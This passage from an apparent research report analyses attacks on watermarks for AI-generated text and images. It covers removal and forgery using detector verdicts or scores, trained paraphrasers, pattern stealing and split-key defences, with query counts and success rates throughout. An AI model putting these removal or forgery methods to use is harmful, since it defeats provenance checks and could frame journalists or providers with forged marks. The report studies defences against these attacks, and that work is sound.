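A score for the whole text helps the attacker choose edits. Each match adds about 0.16 to the score, so a word replacement that lowers it from 4.90 to 4.74 has removed a match. The attacker keeps that edit and undoes any that don't lower the score. About 30% of random replacements remove a match, so the attacker should find the six edits needed in 20 queries. If the detector returns a probability instead, the attacker can convert it to a score. Milis and colleagues report no separate success rates for attacks that use a whole-text score. These attacks take at least twice as many queries as attacks with word scores, and the measurements are slightly noisy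 because replacing a word also changes the results for the next few words. The noise disappears if the attacker writes the text from start to finish, since adding a word at the end doesn't change the earlier results.

An attacker can also use verdicts to find individual matches, much as in the sensitivity attack on images. Undoing the edit that first produced a negative verdict leaves a text with exactly 75 matches, so any replacement that removes a match then changes the verdict. The attacker should find five such replacements in about 17 more tests, and the undone edit is the sixth. The attacker can then return to the original text and make only those six changes.

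| What the detector returns | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 40 for an even chance, 97 to be 95% sure | None |
| Verdict, used to decide when to stop | About 40 | About 40 |
| Verdict, used to test words at the threshold | 6 | About 60 |
| Score for the whole text | 6 | About 20 |
| Score for each word | 6 | A few |

These figures ignore an edit's effect on neighbouring words, and that effect makes blind editing more effective. If each green list depends on the previous word, replacing a word also changes the list for the next one. A blind edit then removes 0.3 matches on average, and about 20 edits are enough. If each list depends on the previous three words, about 10 edits are enough. Attackers who can see the matches benefit too, but they already needed only six edits.

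Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* that typing errors can do even more damage. A language model's software often splits a misspelt word into several tokens, so one wrong letter can disturb the mark in several places. The paper also describes an attacker who is allowed only a few queries to the detector, trains an imitation of it on the answers, and uses the imitation to help choose the edits.

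### An early attack through a detection service

*No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that attackers can use a public detection service to remove and forge watermarks. In its experiments, the service returned a score for each text submitted.

The attacker built unmarked text one token at a time from the watermarked model's suggestions. At each step the model gave its five most likely tokens, as OpenAI's API could at the time, and the attacker used the detector to favour those with low scores. If half the vocabulary is green, all five tokens are green only once in 32 times, so the attacker can nearly always choose one that isn't. To forge a mark, the attacker wrote with a separate model and favoured tokens with high scores.

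Against three watermarks on the model Llama 2 7B, removal succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases and forgery in 85% to 98%. The attacks took 1.5 to 3 queries per token, or roughly 300 to 600 for a 200-token text. For the green-list design, the texts scored about as natural as ordinary marked ones on an automatic measure. Pang and colleagues also proposed adding noise to the scores as a defence.

These results show that publishing scores is dangerous. They are less relevant to a service like OpenAI's, which gives approved users only a verdict. They also don't show how much of the danger comes from the detector, because that requires a comparison with attackers who don't have one.

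### The same attacks with and without a detector

Milis and colleagues made that comparison in October 2026. They used the open model Qwen2.5-7B to generate watermarked answers to 1,000 questions, then tried to remove the marks. The answers averaged about 360 tokens. They also tested forgery by trying to add a mark to 1,000 answers written by people. The detector's false positive rate was 1 in 1,000.

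The attackers either had a smaller model rephrase the whole text or replaced up to 10% of its words. Those without access to the detector got no feedback on their changes. Those who could see its verdicts made gradually stronger changes and kept the first version that got the verdict they wanted. Those who could see a score for each word used the scores to choose the new wording. The researchers tested a green-list design and Gumbel-max, each with one key and with two, for a total of four watermarks. The table gives the average success rate across the four, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

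| Attack | No access | Verdict | Score for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 84% (70–95%) | 92% (81–99%) | 99.9% (99.5–100%) |
| Removal by replacing words | 13% (2–34%) | 15% (2–40%) | 71% (16–99%) |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.2% (0–0.4%) | 0.7% (0.3–1.1%) | 36% (6–79%) |
| Forgery by replacing words | 0.1% (0.1–0.2%) | 0.3% (0.1–0.5%) | 27% (1–56%) |

Rephrasing removed most marks without access to a detector, so access could raise its average success rate by at most 16 percentage points. Seeing the detector's verdicts raised it by eight points. Seeing its scores made a far bigger difference to attackers who wanted to keep most of the original wording. With two-key Gumbel-max, attackers who used scores removed 98% of the marks by replacing a tenth of the words, while those without access removed only 77% by replacing 40%.

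To measure the damage, the researchers used an automatic comparison with the original text, where 0 means no change.

| Attack | No access | Verdict | Score for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 0.054 | 0.046 | 0.063 |
| Removal by replacing words | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Forgery by replacing words | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.024 |

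Attackers who could see the detector's verdicts did about 15% less damage to the text than attackers with no access to the detector, because they could stop as soon as the mark was gone. Attackers who could see its scores did slightly more damage than those with no access, but removed the mark much more often.

An attacker without a detector can make up for much of this disadvantage by rephrasing more heavily. With two-key Gumbel-max, heavier rephrasing raised the success rate without a detector from 82% to 93%, the same as for attackers who see verdicts, but it also raised the damage from 0.052 to 0.060. Rephrasing with a model from a different family removed 99% of the marks, with damage of 0.079. The damage score overstates the harm to attackers who don't need to stay close to the original, such as a student with an essay.

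The 10% limit understates how useful verdicts can be for replacing words, because most attackers reached it before the verdict changed. Milis and colleagues also tried a 40% limit, against a weaker detector that had only one of the mark's two keys. Attackers who stopped at the first negative verdict succeeded 99% of the time. Those who replaced the full 40% without seeing verdicts succeeded 92% of the time and did two and a half times as much damage.

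Verdicts barely help with forgery because blind edits don't bring a text closer to the threshold. In a 200-word text by a person, about 50 words match by chance, and a forger needs 75. A random replacement is as likely to match as the word it replaces, so the count stays around 50, and the detector gives the same answer at 50 matches as at 70. The forger can only keep producing new versions until one passes by chance, which takes about 17,000 attempts on average. Verdicts help much more with removing a mark, because blind edits lower the count on average and the verdict shows when to stop.

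A forger with a genuine marked text could do better by editing it until the detector only just flags it, then using it to test individual words. Milis and colleagues didn't try this, nor did they use verdicts to find individual matches when removing marks. Their results therefore show what simple attacks gain from verdicts, and a more patient attacker could gain more.

The researchers attacked only their own versions of the watermarks on open models, never a deployed service. Their comparison of the three levels of access also leaves out SynthID-Text, which Claude and Gemini use. The main result for removal seems to hold for other models, since blind rephrasing removed 94% of the marks from Gemma 3's text and 92% from SmolLM2's.

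### Better removal without a detector

The blind attackers in this comparison used ordinary models that had not been trained to remove watermarks. Attackers can do better by practising on a watermark of their own.

*Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (Diaa, Aremu and Lukas, 2024) assumes that the attacker knows how a watermark works but doesn't have the provider's key, any of its marked text or access to its detector. The attacker picks a new key, uses it to mark text from a small open model and has another small model write many paraphrases of the results. Because the attacker has the new key, they can test every paraphrase for the mark. They then train the paraphraser to prefer versions that lost the mark and kept their quality.

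The training took less than seven hours on one graphics processor and cost under $10. The trained models evaded each of the four watermarks in the main tests more than 96% of the time, with detectors set to a 1% false positive rate. They also succeeded at least 94% of the time against watermarks they hadn't trained on, so an attacker may not need to know which design a provider uses. Against text from a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, an untrained paraphraser succeeded 62% of the time and ChatGPT 3.5 succeeded 86% of the time. Paraphrasers trained on other watermarks succeeded between 91% and 98% of the time. An automatic judge compared two of these with ChatGPT and rated the quality of their text slightly higher.

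Diaa and colleagues expect that access to the provider's detector could make such attacks substantially more effective. But a method that already works 96% of the time can't succeed much more often. The detector would mainly help the attacker find the few texts that still carry the mark and paraphrase them again. A student about to hand in one essay may care a great deal about being able to check it this way.

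High removal rates can be misleading if the attack ruins the text. In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count a removal as successful only if an automatic judge also accepts the quality of the result. They tested six designs, including a public implementation of SynthID-Text. One attack stripped the mark from 186 of 191 SynthID-Text passages, but only 49 of the results passed the quality check. Asking a language model to rewrite the text worked far better. Of 200 passages, 192 tested positive at first. Rewriting removed the mark from 178 of those, and 170 of the results passed the quality check.

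Plain rewriting succeeded 85% of the time without any help from a detector. Google's and Anthropic's own versions may behave differently, and an automatic judge can miss errors that a teacher would notice. Plain rewriting also had the highest average success on web text for each of the other five designs. Keeping a text detector private does little to stop someone who doesn't mind new wording from removing the mark.

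### Learning the pattern from marked text

Forgers can also work without a detector if they collect enough of a provider's output. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) collected 30,000 responses from a watermarked model and compared them with text from an unmarked one. If a word follows certain other words much more often in the marked text, it is probably green after those words. The attacker then has another model favour such words to forge the mark, or avoid them to remove it.

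Collecting the responses would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in early 2024, and about 10,000 responses were enough for nearly the same results. Over 80% of the forgeries were of acceptable quality and passed as marked text on a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The learned pattern also helped remove the mark from texts of about 1,000 tokens made with the most robust green-list design. A standard paraphraser almost never removed it alone, but succeeded more than 80% of the time with the pattern.

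Verdicts alone don't help a forger get started, but they can make a fairly good forgery method reliable once the forger has learned part of the pattern. When the attacker could generate five forgeries and choose the best, the success rate rose to almost 100%. This is expected, because if each forgery passes 80% of the time and the results are independent, all five fail only about one time in 3,000.

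How well this works depends heavily on the watermark. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a mark that uses the previous two tokens has 2.5 billion possible contexts to learn, and one that uses the previous three has 125 trillion. In tests by Milis and colleagues, learned patterns let attackers forge most texts when the mark used two preceding tokens, but at most 3% when it used three. SynthID-Text used four in its published experiments, which should make its pattern even harder to learn. Using several keys also helps. When Pang and colleagues tried the method of Jovanović and colleagues on a green-list mark, using three keys reduced its success from 91% to 13%, but also made the mark easier to remove.

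Li and colleagues tested the same method and found that at most 1% of its forgeries passed the detector, far below the original result. In the same tests, another method's forgeries passed 98% to 100% of the time, and 47% to 64% of them were also of acceptable quality. But this second method needs the probabilities that the provider's model gives to possible next words, which a provider can withhold. For removal, the best of five learned methods did only slightly better on average than ordinary paraphrasing. It was ahead by 13 and 3 percentage points in two settings and behind by 3 and 2 in the other two.

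Recent attacks try to work with less data. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) used 10,000 marked texts, deliberately fewer than earlier methods called for.

*RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to rewrite text so that it resembled watermarked text and kept its meaning, using only 100 pairs of an unmarked text and a watermarked model's paraphrase of it. Across six watermark designs, 36% to 62% of the rewrites passed the detector as watermarked and stayed close to the original meaning. The method isn't yet dependable, though. On the watermark where it did best, doubling the pairs to 200 reduced success from about 61% to 25%. The six designs also didn't include SynthID-Text.

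### Why forgery may do more harm than removal

People act on positive results, and forgery makes those results less reliable. Suppose the 1,000 suspicious pictures in the earlier example were texts. The detector would find 180 genuine marks and almost no false ones. If forgers then added a mark to 60 of the human-written texts, a quarter of the positive results would be wrong. Removing 60 of the genuine marks would do much less harm to the evidence, because the share of AI texts among the negative results would rise only from 39% to 43%.

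The simplest forgery is to change a few words of a genuine marked text, and it nearly always works. Pang and colleagues used GPT-4 to make marked texts false by changing fewer than three words, and 94% of the results still tested positive. In one example, a biography of Alan Turing kept its full score after edits that moved his birth from 1912 to 1950 and made him American. But this kind of forger can't stray far from what the provider's model would produce.

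Forgers who know the pattern, or can see scores, don't have this restriction. Jovanović and colleagues used a model with weak safeguards to answer harmful requests. One of the watermarked models refused all of these requests, yet between 77% and 96% of the answers passed as that model's work, depending on the watermark. People could then blame a provider for instructions or abuse that its model would never have produced. If such forgeries were common, the provider could also plausibly deny responsibility for harmful text that its model did write.

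Forgery can frame individuals too. Jovanović and colleagues note that some watermarks can encode a customer's identity, so a forged mark could incriminate a particular user. Even if the mark identifies nobody, somebody could change a tenth of the words in a journalist's article so that it tests positive, then circulate it as the original draft. In tests by Milis and colleagues, this kind of edit worked on up to 56% of human texts when the attacker could see a score for each word, but on at most 0.5% when the attacker saw only a verdict. The journalist could respond by showing that the real draft tests negative, but would need access to a detector or help from someone who has it.

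## Whether query limits, coarse answers and noise hold

A provider can open its detector to everyone and still limit the answers it gives. It can cap the number of checks per account, look for people who keep uploading versions of the same item, give verdicts instead of scores, or add random noise. Researchers have measured what verdicts reveal and have run one test of noise. The case for capping checks and looking for repeated uploads rests mostly on arithmetic and argument.

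### Caps on the number of checks

A cap doesn't change how many queries an attack needs, only how long they take:

days = queries needed / (accounts × daily checks per account)

Some attacks on images need many queries. In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) tested three watermarks on 200 photographs and allowed an attacker 2,000 yes-or-no answers per picture. Two of the watermarks were recent neural designs, and the third, Broken Arrows, dates from 2008. To remove every mark, the attacker had to change the pixels five to six times as much in the Broken Arrows pictures as in the others. The choice of watermark can therefore matter as much as the query limit, although Broken Arrows did worse than the neural designs when the attacker rebuilt the picture with another neural network.

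The table assumes ten checks a day, roughly the Gemini app's limit for images, and applies the same limit to text.

| What the attacker does | Queries | One account | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrases a text until the detector finds no mark | Up to 7 | 1 day | Same day |
| Removes the mark from a small picture | 30 | 3 days | Same day |
| Finds the matching words in a 200-word text from verdicts | 60 | 6 days | Same day |
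| Writes 200 tokens with the help of scores | 300–600 | 1–2 months | Same day |
| Uses the full budget of 2,000 on one picture | 2,000 | 200 days | 2 days |
| Forges a mark on a 200-word text by luck | 17,000 | 4.7 years | 17 days |
| Works out a secret mixing rule for images | 268 million | 73,500 years | 735 years |

The first row shows the most effective of Milis and colleagues' verdict-based attacks on text, and a cap of ten queries barely affects it. A cap of one query a day would stretch the 30-query attack on a picture to a month, but it would also limit honest users to one query a day.

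Auditors need far more checks than most attackers do, so any single limit high enough for an audit would also allow most attacks. Showing that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 files, for example, takes about 3,000 checks, a hundred times as many as the attack on the small picture took.

Query caps are more useful against people who attack in bulk. At 10 queries a day per account, removing the marks from 10,000 pictures at 30 queries each would take 100 accounts 300 days. But bulk attackers may switch to methods that don't use the detector. *SweepMark* (2026), which presents an attack on audio watermarks, lists query costs and service restrictions as drawbacks of methods that rely on a detector, and its own method doesn't query one.

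None of this evidence tests a query limit on a real detector. The closest evidence comes from Pang and colleagues, who found that limiting how often forgers could query a watermarked language model significantly reduced their success at learning its pattern. That result supports limiting how much marked text one customer can collect, but we can infer little from it about limiting detector queries.

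### Watching for near-identical uploads

The auditor uploads 3,000 different files, while the attacker uploads 30 versions of one picture. A provider could therefore set a lower limit on similar uploads than on total uploads.

People who try to fool image classifiers leave the same trail, because they also submit many slightly altered copies of a picture and watch the answers. Lee and Chang cite Blacklight, a 2022 defence against such attacks on neural networks. Such defences generally store a compact fingerprint of each upload and raise an alarm when too many nearly match. The same method suits text that an attacker edits word by word. A 200-word text contains 197 sequences of four consecutive words, and replacing one word changes at most four of them, so two successive versions share about 98% of their sequences.

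The idea isn't new to watermarking either. Pang and colleagues cite *Are you threatening me?*, a 2014 paper on "smart" watermark detectors, and recommend that detection services look for anomalies. But neither they nor Lee and Chang tested such monitoring on a detector for AI watermarks, and Lee and Chang warn that these defences were built for a different kind of attack and give different guarantees. It is therefore unknown how many attackers the monitoring would catch and how many honest users it would block.

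Honest people upload near-identical items too. A photographer may test every saved version of a picture to find out when the mark appeared, and a student may do the same with drafts. When a picture spreads online, thousands of people may check copies that different websites have cropped and compressed. If the provider compares uploads only within each account, an attacker can send each version from a different one. If it compares them across all accounts, it has to distinguish the attacker from the many honest users checking the same picture. It might be stricter about pictures that appear nowhere else online, but that would also restrict a photographer testing unpublished work.

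Monitoring for similar queries also misses attackers who rephrase, because each new paraphrase can share few word sequences with the last. An attacker who needs only seven queries leaves few to compare.

A daily cap on queries can make repeated uploads harder to detect. If Google used the portal's 24-hour fingerprints to look for them, it could catch someone who tested 30 versions in an afternoon. A cap of ten a day would spread the same attack over three days, and the portal would no longer have the first versions' fingerprints when the last ones arrived. For the two controls to work together, the provider has to keep records of uploads for longer, which gives honest users less privacy.

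### Verdicts in place of scores

Milis and colleagues found that, for text, a verdict helps attackers much less than a score does. Giving only a verdict protects images less, because an attacker can submit a long series of tiny changes without spoiling the picture, as the 30-query attack did.

Coarse answers hurt people who need to know how strong the evidence is. Suppose two texts score 4.1 and 9.8 on the green-list test. About 2 in 100,000 unmarked texts would score 4.1 or higher, and practically none would reach 9.8, but users see only "watermarked" for both. A school that could see the scores might drop the first case and pursue the second.

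Rounding the score is a poor compromise. In the 200-word example, each match adds 0.16, so a score rounded to the nearest whole number changes after about every six matches. An attacker is never far from a point where one more match changes the answer, and can test individual words there. This especially helps a forger. A human text with 50 matches scores 0, and its rounded score rises to 1 at 54 matches, so the forger can find four matching words, see the change and continue. If the detector gave only a verdict, its answer wouldn't change until the text had 75 matches.

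Adding a third answer, "uncertain", makes removal harder but forgery easier. Suppose the detector answers "watermarked" at a score of 4 or more and "uncertain" between 3 and 4. An attacker who wants a clear negative must now eliminate 12 matches from the example text instead of six. But about one human text in 600 would be rated "uncertain" by luck, compared with one in 17,000 rated "watermarked", and a forger who found an "uncertain" text could use it to test words. The third answer also warns honest users when the evidence is weak. A provider worried mainly about removal might accept this trade, but one worried about false accusations has more reason to refuse it.

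### Noise in the answer

Pang and colleagues adapted their defence from differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to published statistics that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data was included. Their defence is meant to hide whether a particular word matches the key. The detector adds a random number drawn from a bell curve to the score before returning it, so the scores of two texts that differ in one word differ mainly by chance.

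The amount of noise depends on how much one replacement can change the score. In the 200-word example, if each green list depends on the previous word, replacing one word can change two matches, which together shift the score by 0.33. Pang and colleagues tried several noise levels and chose the one that gave the best protection while lowering accuracy by no more than two percentage points. At that level, the detector's accuracy for the green-list design on Llama 2 7B fell from 98.2% to 97.2%, and the success rate of forgery fell from 98% to zero.

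Accuracy falls by only one percentage point, but that figure doesn't show how many of the errors are false alarms. If the chosen noise setting of 4 means a standard deviation of four times 0.33, or about 1.3, then the noise makes the spread of unmarked texts' scores about 1.65 times as wide. At the usual threshold of 4, the false positive rate would rise from 3 in 100,000 to roughly 750 in 100,000. Restoring the old rate would mean raising the threshold to about 6.6, far above the example text's score of 4.9. These figures were calculated for one short text, not measured in the experiment, but they suggest that noise does the most harm on short texts, where detection is already weakest.

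An attacker could defeat the simplest version of the defence, which draws new noise for every query, by submitting the same text many times and averaging the answers. Averaging 100 answers would reduce the noise to a tenth of its size. To recognise the 0.16 that one match contributes, the attacker would need roughly 500 queries for each version of the text. Pang and colleagues prevent this by computing the noise from the text and a secret key, so the same text always gets the same noise and averaging can't reduce it.

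A patient attacker can still vary the text. Pang and colleagues point out that an attacker could replace several words at once, which changes the score more than a single replacement does, and work out from the answers which words match, though they expect this to take many more queries. An attacker could also test a single word by keeping it fixed, changing the others at random and averaging the answers, since each version gets its own noise. The forgery result of zero comes from an attacker who didn't adapt to the noise, so it doesn't show what an adaptive attacker could do.

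Pang and colleagues say that noise works less well against removal, because an attacker who learns nothing from the answers can still remove marks by editing at random. Fixed noise may even make removal easier. With the noise assumed above, a text that truly scores 4.9 would get a reading below 4 about a quarter of the time. The attacker could keep making trivial changes, such as adding a comma, until a version got a reading below 4, which would take about four tries. The noise for that version never changes, so everyone else who checked it would get the same negative result.

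Milis and colleagues mention, but leave for future work, a related defence in which the detector answers by coin flip when a text scores near the threshold. If it flipped a new coin each time, people could discover the uncertain zone by submitting the same text twice. Fixing the result for each text would prevent this, but an attacker in that zone would need only about two versions to get a negative. Both defences seem better suited to protecting the key than to keeping one marked essay from passing.

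### Hiding the boundary

A provider can make a detector's answers harder to use without changing them. Lee and colleagues' 2025 proposal for image watermarks does this with a secret mixing rule that hides which of the generator's starting numbers are closest to zero.

The defence rotates the whole list of numbers in a secret way before the generator uses it. For example, if the coded numbers are 0.1 and 2, rotating them by 45 degrees gives about −1.34 and 1.48. The attacker sees two numbers well away from zero and can't tell that one of the originals was close to changing sign. The detector reverses the rotation and reads the signs as before. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 the rotation mixes 16,384 numbers, so any change the attacker makes spreads over all the coded numbers as if it were random.

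Lee and colleagues prove that no efficient attacker can then do better than someone who adds random noise of the same size, under these conditions:

- Without the key, marked starting numbers look like ordinary random ones.
- The provider picks the rotation uniformly at random from all possible ones.
- The detector accepts everything within a fixed distance of a marked item, with no hidden exceptions.
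- The attacker can collect marked items but gets no answers from the detector.

The third condition rules out a detector with a back door. Lee and colleagues describe one that rejects any picture with an added trace of two other marked pictures. An attacker could use it to remove the mark with an arbitrarily small change. The last condition fails as soon as a provider opens its detector. Lee and colleagues suspected that enough answers from the detector would reveal something about the rotation, and Lee and Chang confirmed this a year later.

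In the attack in the table's last row, Lee and Chang used 268 million answers to recover every direction of the rotation fairly accurately. The average score was between 0.87 and 0.99, depending on how many errors the detector tolerated, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.008. The computation took about 23 hours on five graphics processors. That time can't include generating a picture for each query, which would take one processor about 21 years at their 2.5 seconds per picture.

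The defence and a cap therefore support each other. At ten checks a day, an attacker would need about 900,000 accounts to find the rotation within a month. But the provider uses the same rotation for every picture, so one success would expose all of them. Honest users get the same answers as before, while generation takes 8.5% longer and the rotation takes up about one gigabyte of memory. For the larger Stable Diffusion XL, storing the rotation in the same way would take about 17 gigabytes.

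Lee and Chang expect that someone who adapts each query to the last answer could probably break their design too. The attacker would first work out the extra rotation the design adds for one picture, then isolate the permanent rotation. This would still take tens of millions of queries. Removing the mark from just one picture doesn't require knowing these rotations.

### Getting round the limits

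Per-account query limits rely on each person having only one account. Lee and Chang point out that a step-by-step attack has to wait for each answer. The attacker can still send the next query from a different account. With 200 accounts and a five-second wait for each answer, an attacker could make 2,000 queries in under three hours, with only ten from each account.

A deliberate delay, which Lee and Chang also mention, would affect such an attacker more. If every answer took an hour, 2,000 successive queries would take up to 83 days, no matter how many accounts the attacker had. But the 30-query attack would take little more than a day, and a reporter checking a picture during breaking news would also have to wait an hour.

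Pang and colleagues recommend verifying users' identities to stop one person from posing as many users. This would make each account harder to get, though how much harder is unknown, and it would turn away people who have good reason not to identify themselves. It also conflicts with California's limits on collecting users' personal information. Verification doesn't help when someone borrows or steals a genuine login, and under the EU Code, a newsroom's or school's login has no query limit.

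An attacker can also combine the limits of several services that read the same mark, as the portal, the Gemini app and Chrome do with Google's. If three services each allowed ten checks a day of the same picture, the 2,000-query attack would take 67 days instead of 200. The services could pool their counts and fingerprints to enforce one shared limit, but different companies would then have to tell each other what their users check.

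No limit works on a detector that people run on their own devices. Gesny and Giboulot consider recent neural watermarks fully compromised once the detector is public, because these designs have no separate secret key. With a complete copy of the detector, their attacker removed such marks with a typical change of about a quarter of a colour level on a scale of 0 to 255. Removing Broken Arrows, a watermark that does have a separate key, took a change about ten times as large, even when the attacker also had the key.

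A provider may lose control over access to detection even if it never releases its detector. Lee and Chang mention reverse-SynthID, a popular open-source program that approximates Google's detector, but they don't measure how closely its answers match Google's. If the match is close, an attacker can do most of the work of removing a mark on a private computer and use the portal only once, at the end.

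### What accounts and logs add

A provider that requires accounts can still close them. Suppose it watches for similar uploads and closes any account that submits 20 versions of one picture. The 30-query attack then needs two accounts and the 2,000-query attack needs 100. This is a modest obstacle to a determined attacker, but it is probably enough to deter someone who has only one account and uses it for other things, such as email. The strength of the deterrent is a judgement, because none of the experiments on detector queries put real people at risk of losing an account.

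Logs can also help after an attack has succeeded. If a fake picture of a politician spreads without a mark, the provider could search its records for earlier uploads that resemble it. A series of uploads whose results change from "watermarked" to "not detected" would be good evidence that someone removed the mark, and the records might identify the account. Even a few queries could leave this evidence, so logs can help the provider find small attacks that a query cap misses.

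To search this way, the provider must keep fingerprints for weeks or months, linked to accounts. These records may exceed the minimal data the EU Code lets it keep after a check, and they would also show which pictures a journalist was investigating before publication. A provider could reduce this risk by keeping only the series in which a positive verdict turned negative after small changes, and deleting the rest after a day.

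## Publishing half of the key

Query limits and account checks stop working once people can run a detector on their own computers. Milis and colleagues propose marking each text with two keys and publishing a detector for only one of them. Anyone could then check a text, while the provider would keep the other detector private. The split key is meant to let the provider notice when someone has used the public detector to remove or forge a mark, but it doesn't make forgery infeasible, as a cryptographic signature would.

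### A mark with two keys

*Fast public-key watermarking of compressed video* (Hartung and Girod, 1997) proposed publishing part of a video watermark's key. The key was a long sequence of random-looking values added faintly to the picture. *Review Skema Public-Key Watermarking untuk Proteksi Copyright pada Distribusi Produk Multimedia* (Munir, Riyanto and Sutikno, 2006) explains how this works. The owner might copy every fourth value of the secret key into the public key and fill the gaps with random values. The public detector then measures about a quarter of the mark's strength. Attackers can use the public key to subtract that quarter, but the owner can still find the rest.

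The owner can publish another key made from unused values, but attackers can subtract that part too. If each public key uses a quarter of the values, none are left after four keys. Giving each user a different public key is no safer, because people who average enough of these keys can reconstruct the secret one. Munir and colleagues conclude that the scheme doesn't withstand deliberate attacks.

Milis and colleagues apply the idea to text and add a test for attacks on the published part. They start from TextSeal, a text watermark developed at Meta that already uses two keys. For each word, the software picks one of the keys at random, with equal probability, to guide the choice. The public detector tests the text with one key. The provider's full test combines the scores under both keys, because the text doesn't show which key guided which word.

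Splitting the key makes the mark harder for the public to detect. Suppose a provider uses the public key's green lists to choose half the words in an 800-word text and the secret key's lists to choose the rest. As in the earlier example, 40% of the words chosen under a key match that key's list. The public detector finds 160 matches among the 400 words chosen under the public key, and about 100 chance matches among the other 400. The total is 260, compared with the 200 expected by chance, for a score of 4.9. With a single key, a 200-word text reached the same score.

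In tests of TextSeal at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the public detector found the mark in 91% of unedited texts and the full test found it in 98%. These texts averaged about 360 tokens. On the first 100 tokens alone, the rates were 25% and 58%.

### Comparing the two scores

The coin flip treats both keys alike, so a text should score about the same under each unless someone has attacked one of them. This holds for marked and unmarked text. The tampering test measures the imbalance:

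T = S_pub − S_priv

Here S_pub is the text's total score under the public key, and S_priv is its total under the private key. An attacker who uses the public detector to remove a mark lowers S_pub much more than S_priv, so T becomes negative. A forger raises S_pub, so T becomes positive.

The 800-word text starts with 260 matches under each key. Suppose an attacker can see which words match the public key and replaces some of them with words that don't. The attacker can't see which words match the private key, so the number of private matches hardly changes. The table leaves out any effects of these replacements on neighbouring words.

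| Words replaced | Public matches | Private matches | Public score | Full score | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | 260 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 0 |
| 12 | 248 | 259 | 3.9 | 6.2 | −11 |
| 55 | 205 | 257 | 0.4 | 3.6 | −52 |
| 80 | 180 | 255 | −1.6 | 2.0 | −75 |

With a threshold of 4, twelve replacements are enough to evade the public detector, but the full test still finds the mark. After 55 or 80 replacements, the full test misses it too, and the provider then has to judge whether T is too low to be due to chance.

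After 80 replacements, 125 words match only the public key and 200 match only the private one. The remaining words match both or neither and don't affect T. If nobody had used the public detector, each of those 325 words would have been equally likely to match either key. The sign-flip test therefore gives each word's difference a random plus or minus sign, adds up the results and repeats this 50,000 times. The share of random totals at least as low as the real one estimates how often chance would produce a total that low.

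For a T of −75, the probability is about 1 in 50,000, so the provider reports tampering. For a T of −52, it is about 1 in 370, which is above the 1 in 1,000 threshold that Milis and colleagues use. The attacker who replaced 55 words has succeeded but can't confirm it, because the public detector shows neither the full score nor T.

The provider runs the full test first. If that test finds no mark, the provider tests for removal, and if it finds one, the provider tests for forgery. Either the full test or the removal test can wrongly flag text that never had a mark, so about 2 in 1,000 such texts would trigger a false alarm. Genuine marked text goes through only the forgery test after the full test, and the forgery test wrongly flagged about 10 of 5,992 unaltered texts.

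### What gets past each test

Milis and colleagues tried to remove marks from 1,000 texts and forge them on another 1,000. In the table, "guided" attackers could see every word's score under the public key, and "blind" attackers had no detector. Each column gives the share of all texts that got past that test and every earlier one.

| Attack | Public detector | Full test | Tampering test |
|---|---|---|---|
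| Removal, blind rephrasing | 92% | 82% | 82% |
| Removal, guided rephrasing | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Removal, 10% of words replaced blindly | 32% | 7% | 7% |
| Removal, 10% replaced with guidance | 99.8% | 79% | 32% |
| Removal, 20% replaced blindly | 63% | 27% | 27% |
| Removal, 20% replaced with guidance | 99.9% | 99% | 3% |
| Forgery, guided rephrasing | 21% | 8% | 7% |
| Forgery, 10% replaced with guidance | 56% | 23% | 18% |
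| Forgery, 20% replaced with guidance | 99% | 85% | 19% |
| Forgery, 40% replaced with guidance | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0% |

An attacker who replaces a fifth of the words with the detector's help is caught far more often than one who replaces them blindly, because the guided edits damage only the part of the mark that depends on the public half of the key. The detector does help with lighter attacks. Attackers who replace a tenth of the words succeed almost five times as often with its help as without it. At the gentlest rephrasing setting, attackers succeeded 86% of the time with its help and 59% without it.

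Publishing only half of the key still protects the provider much better than publishing both halves. When attackers could see the word scores for both halves, replacing a tenth of the words removed 98% of the marks and forged 48%. With only half published, these figures fell to 32% and 18%.

The defence works less well where the mark is weak. In a smaller test across 17 languages, guided attackers replaced up to a fifth of the words. In English, 1% of the removals got past both of the provider's tests, compared with 64% in Hindi. Each language had at most 72 texts, so the rates for individual languages are rough.

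### Attackers who know about the second key

Someone who understands the design can aim for the gap between the full test and the tampering test, where the 55-word attack landed. Milis and colleagues simulated attackers who continued past the public threshold. To remove a mark, the attackers continued until the detector's p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score so high, was 10, 100 or 1,000 times the threshold. To forge one, they continued until the p-value was below the threshold by the same factor.

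Of these targets, 100 worked best for removing the marks by replacing up to a fifth of the words. About 31% of attempts got past both tests, compared with 26% for blind replacement, and they did half as much damage to the text. At 1,000, the imbalance exposed nearly all attempts, and fewer than 1% succeeded. Guided rephrasing succeeded up to 99% of the time, compared with 81% for blind rephrasing, which did similar damage.

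Forgery is the more serious weakness. When forgers accounted for the tampering test, 45% of their word-replacement forgeries got past the provider, up from 19%. Forgers without access to the detector almost never succeed, so nearly all of this risk comes from publishing it.

These attackers need scores, which limits what a provider can safely publish, because anyone who downloads the public key can compute a score for every word. The provider could instead keep the key on its server and return only verdicts, as Milis and colleagues expect a real service to do. People would then once again have to send their texts to the provider, which could limit their queries.

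Attackers who saw only the detector's verdicts never set off the tampering alarm in these experiments. They choose their edits blindly, so they weaken both halves of the mark equally and T stays near zero. The next table shows the results when they could replace up to 40% of the words.

| When the attacker stops | Fools the public detector | Gets past the provider | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first negative verdict | 99% | 10% | 0.022 |
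| After twice as many edits | 93% | 54% | 0.042 |
| After three times as many edits | 95% | 68% | 0.052 |
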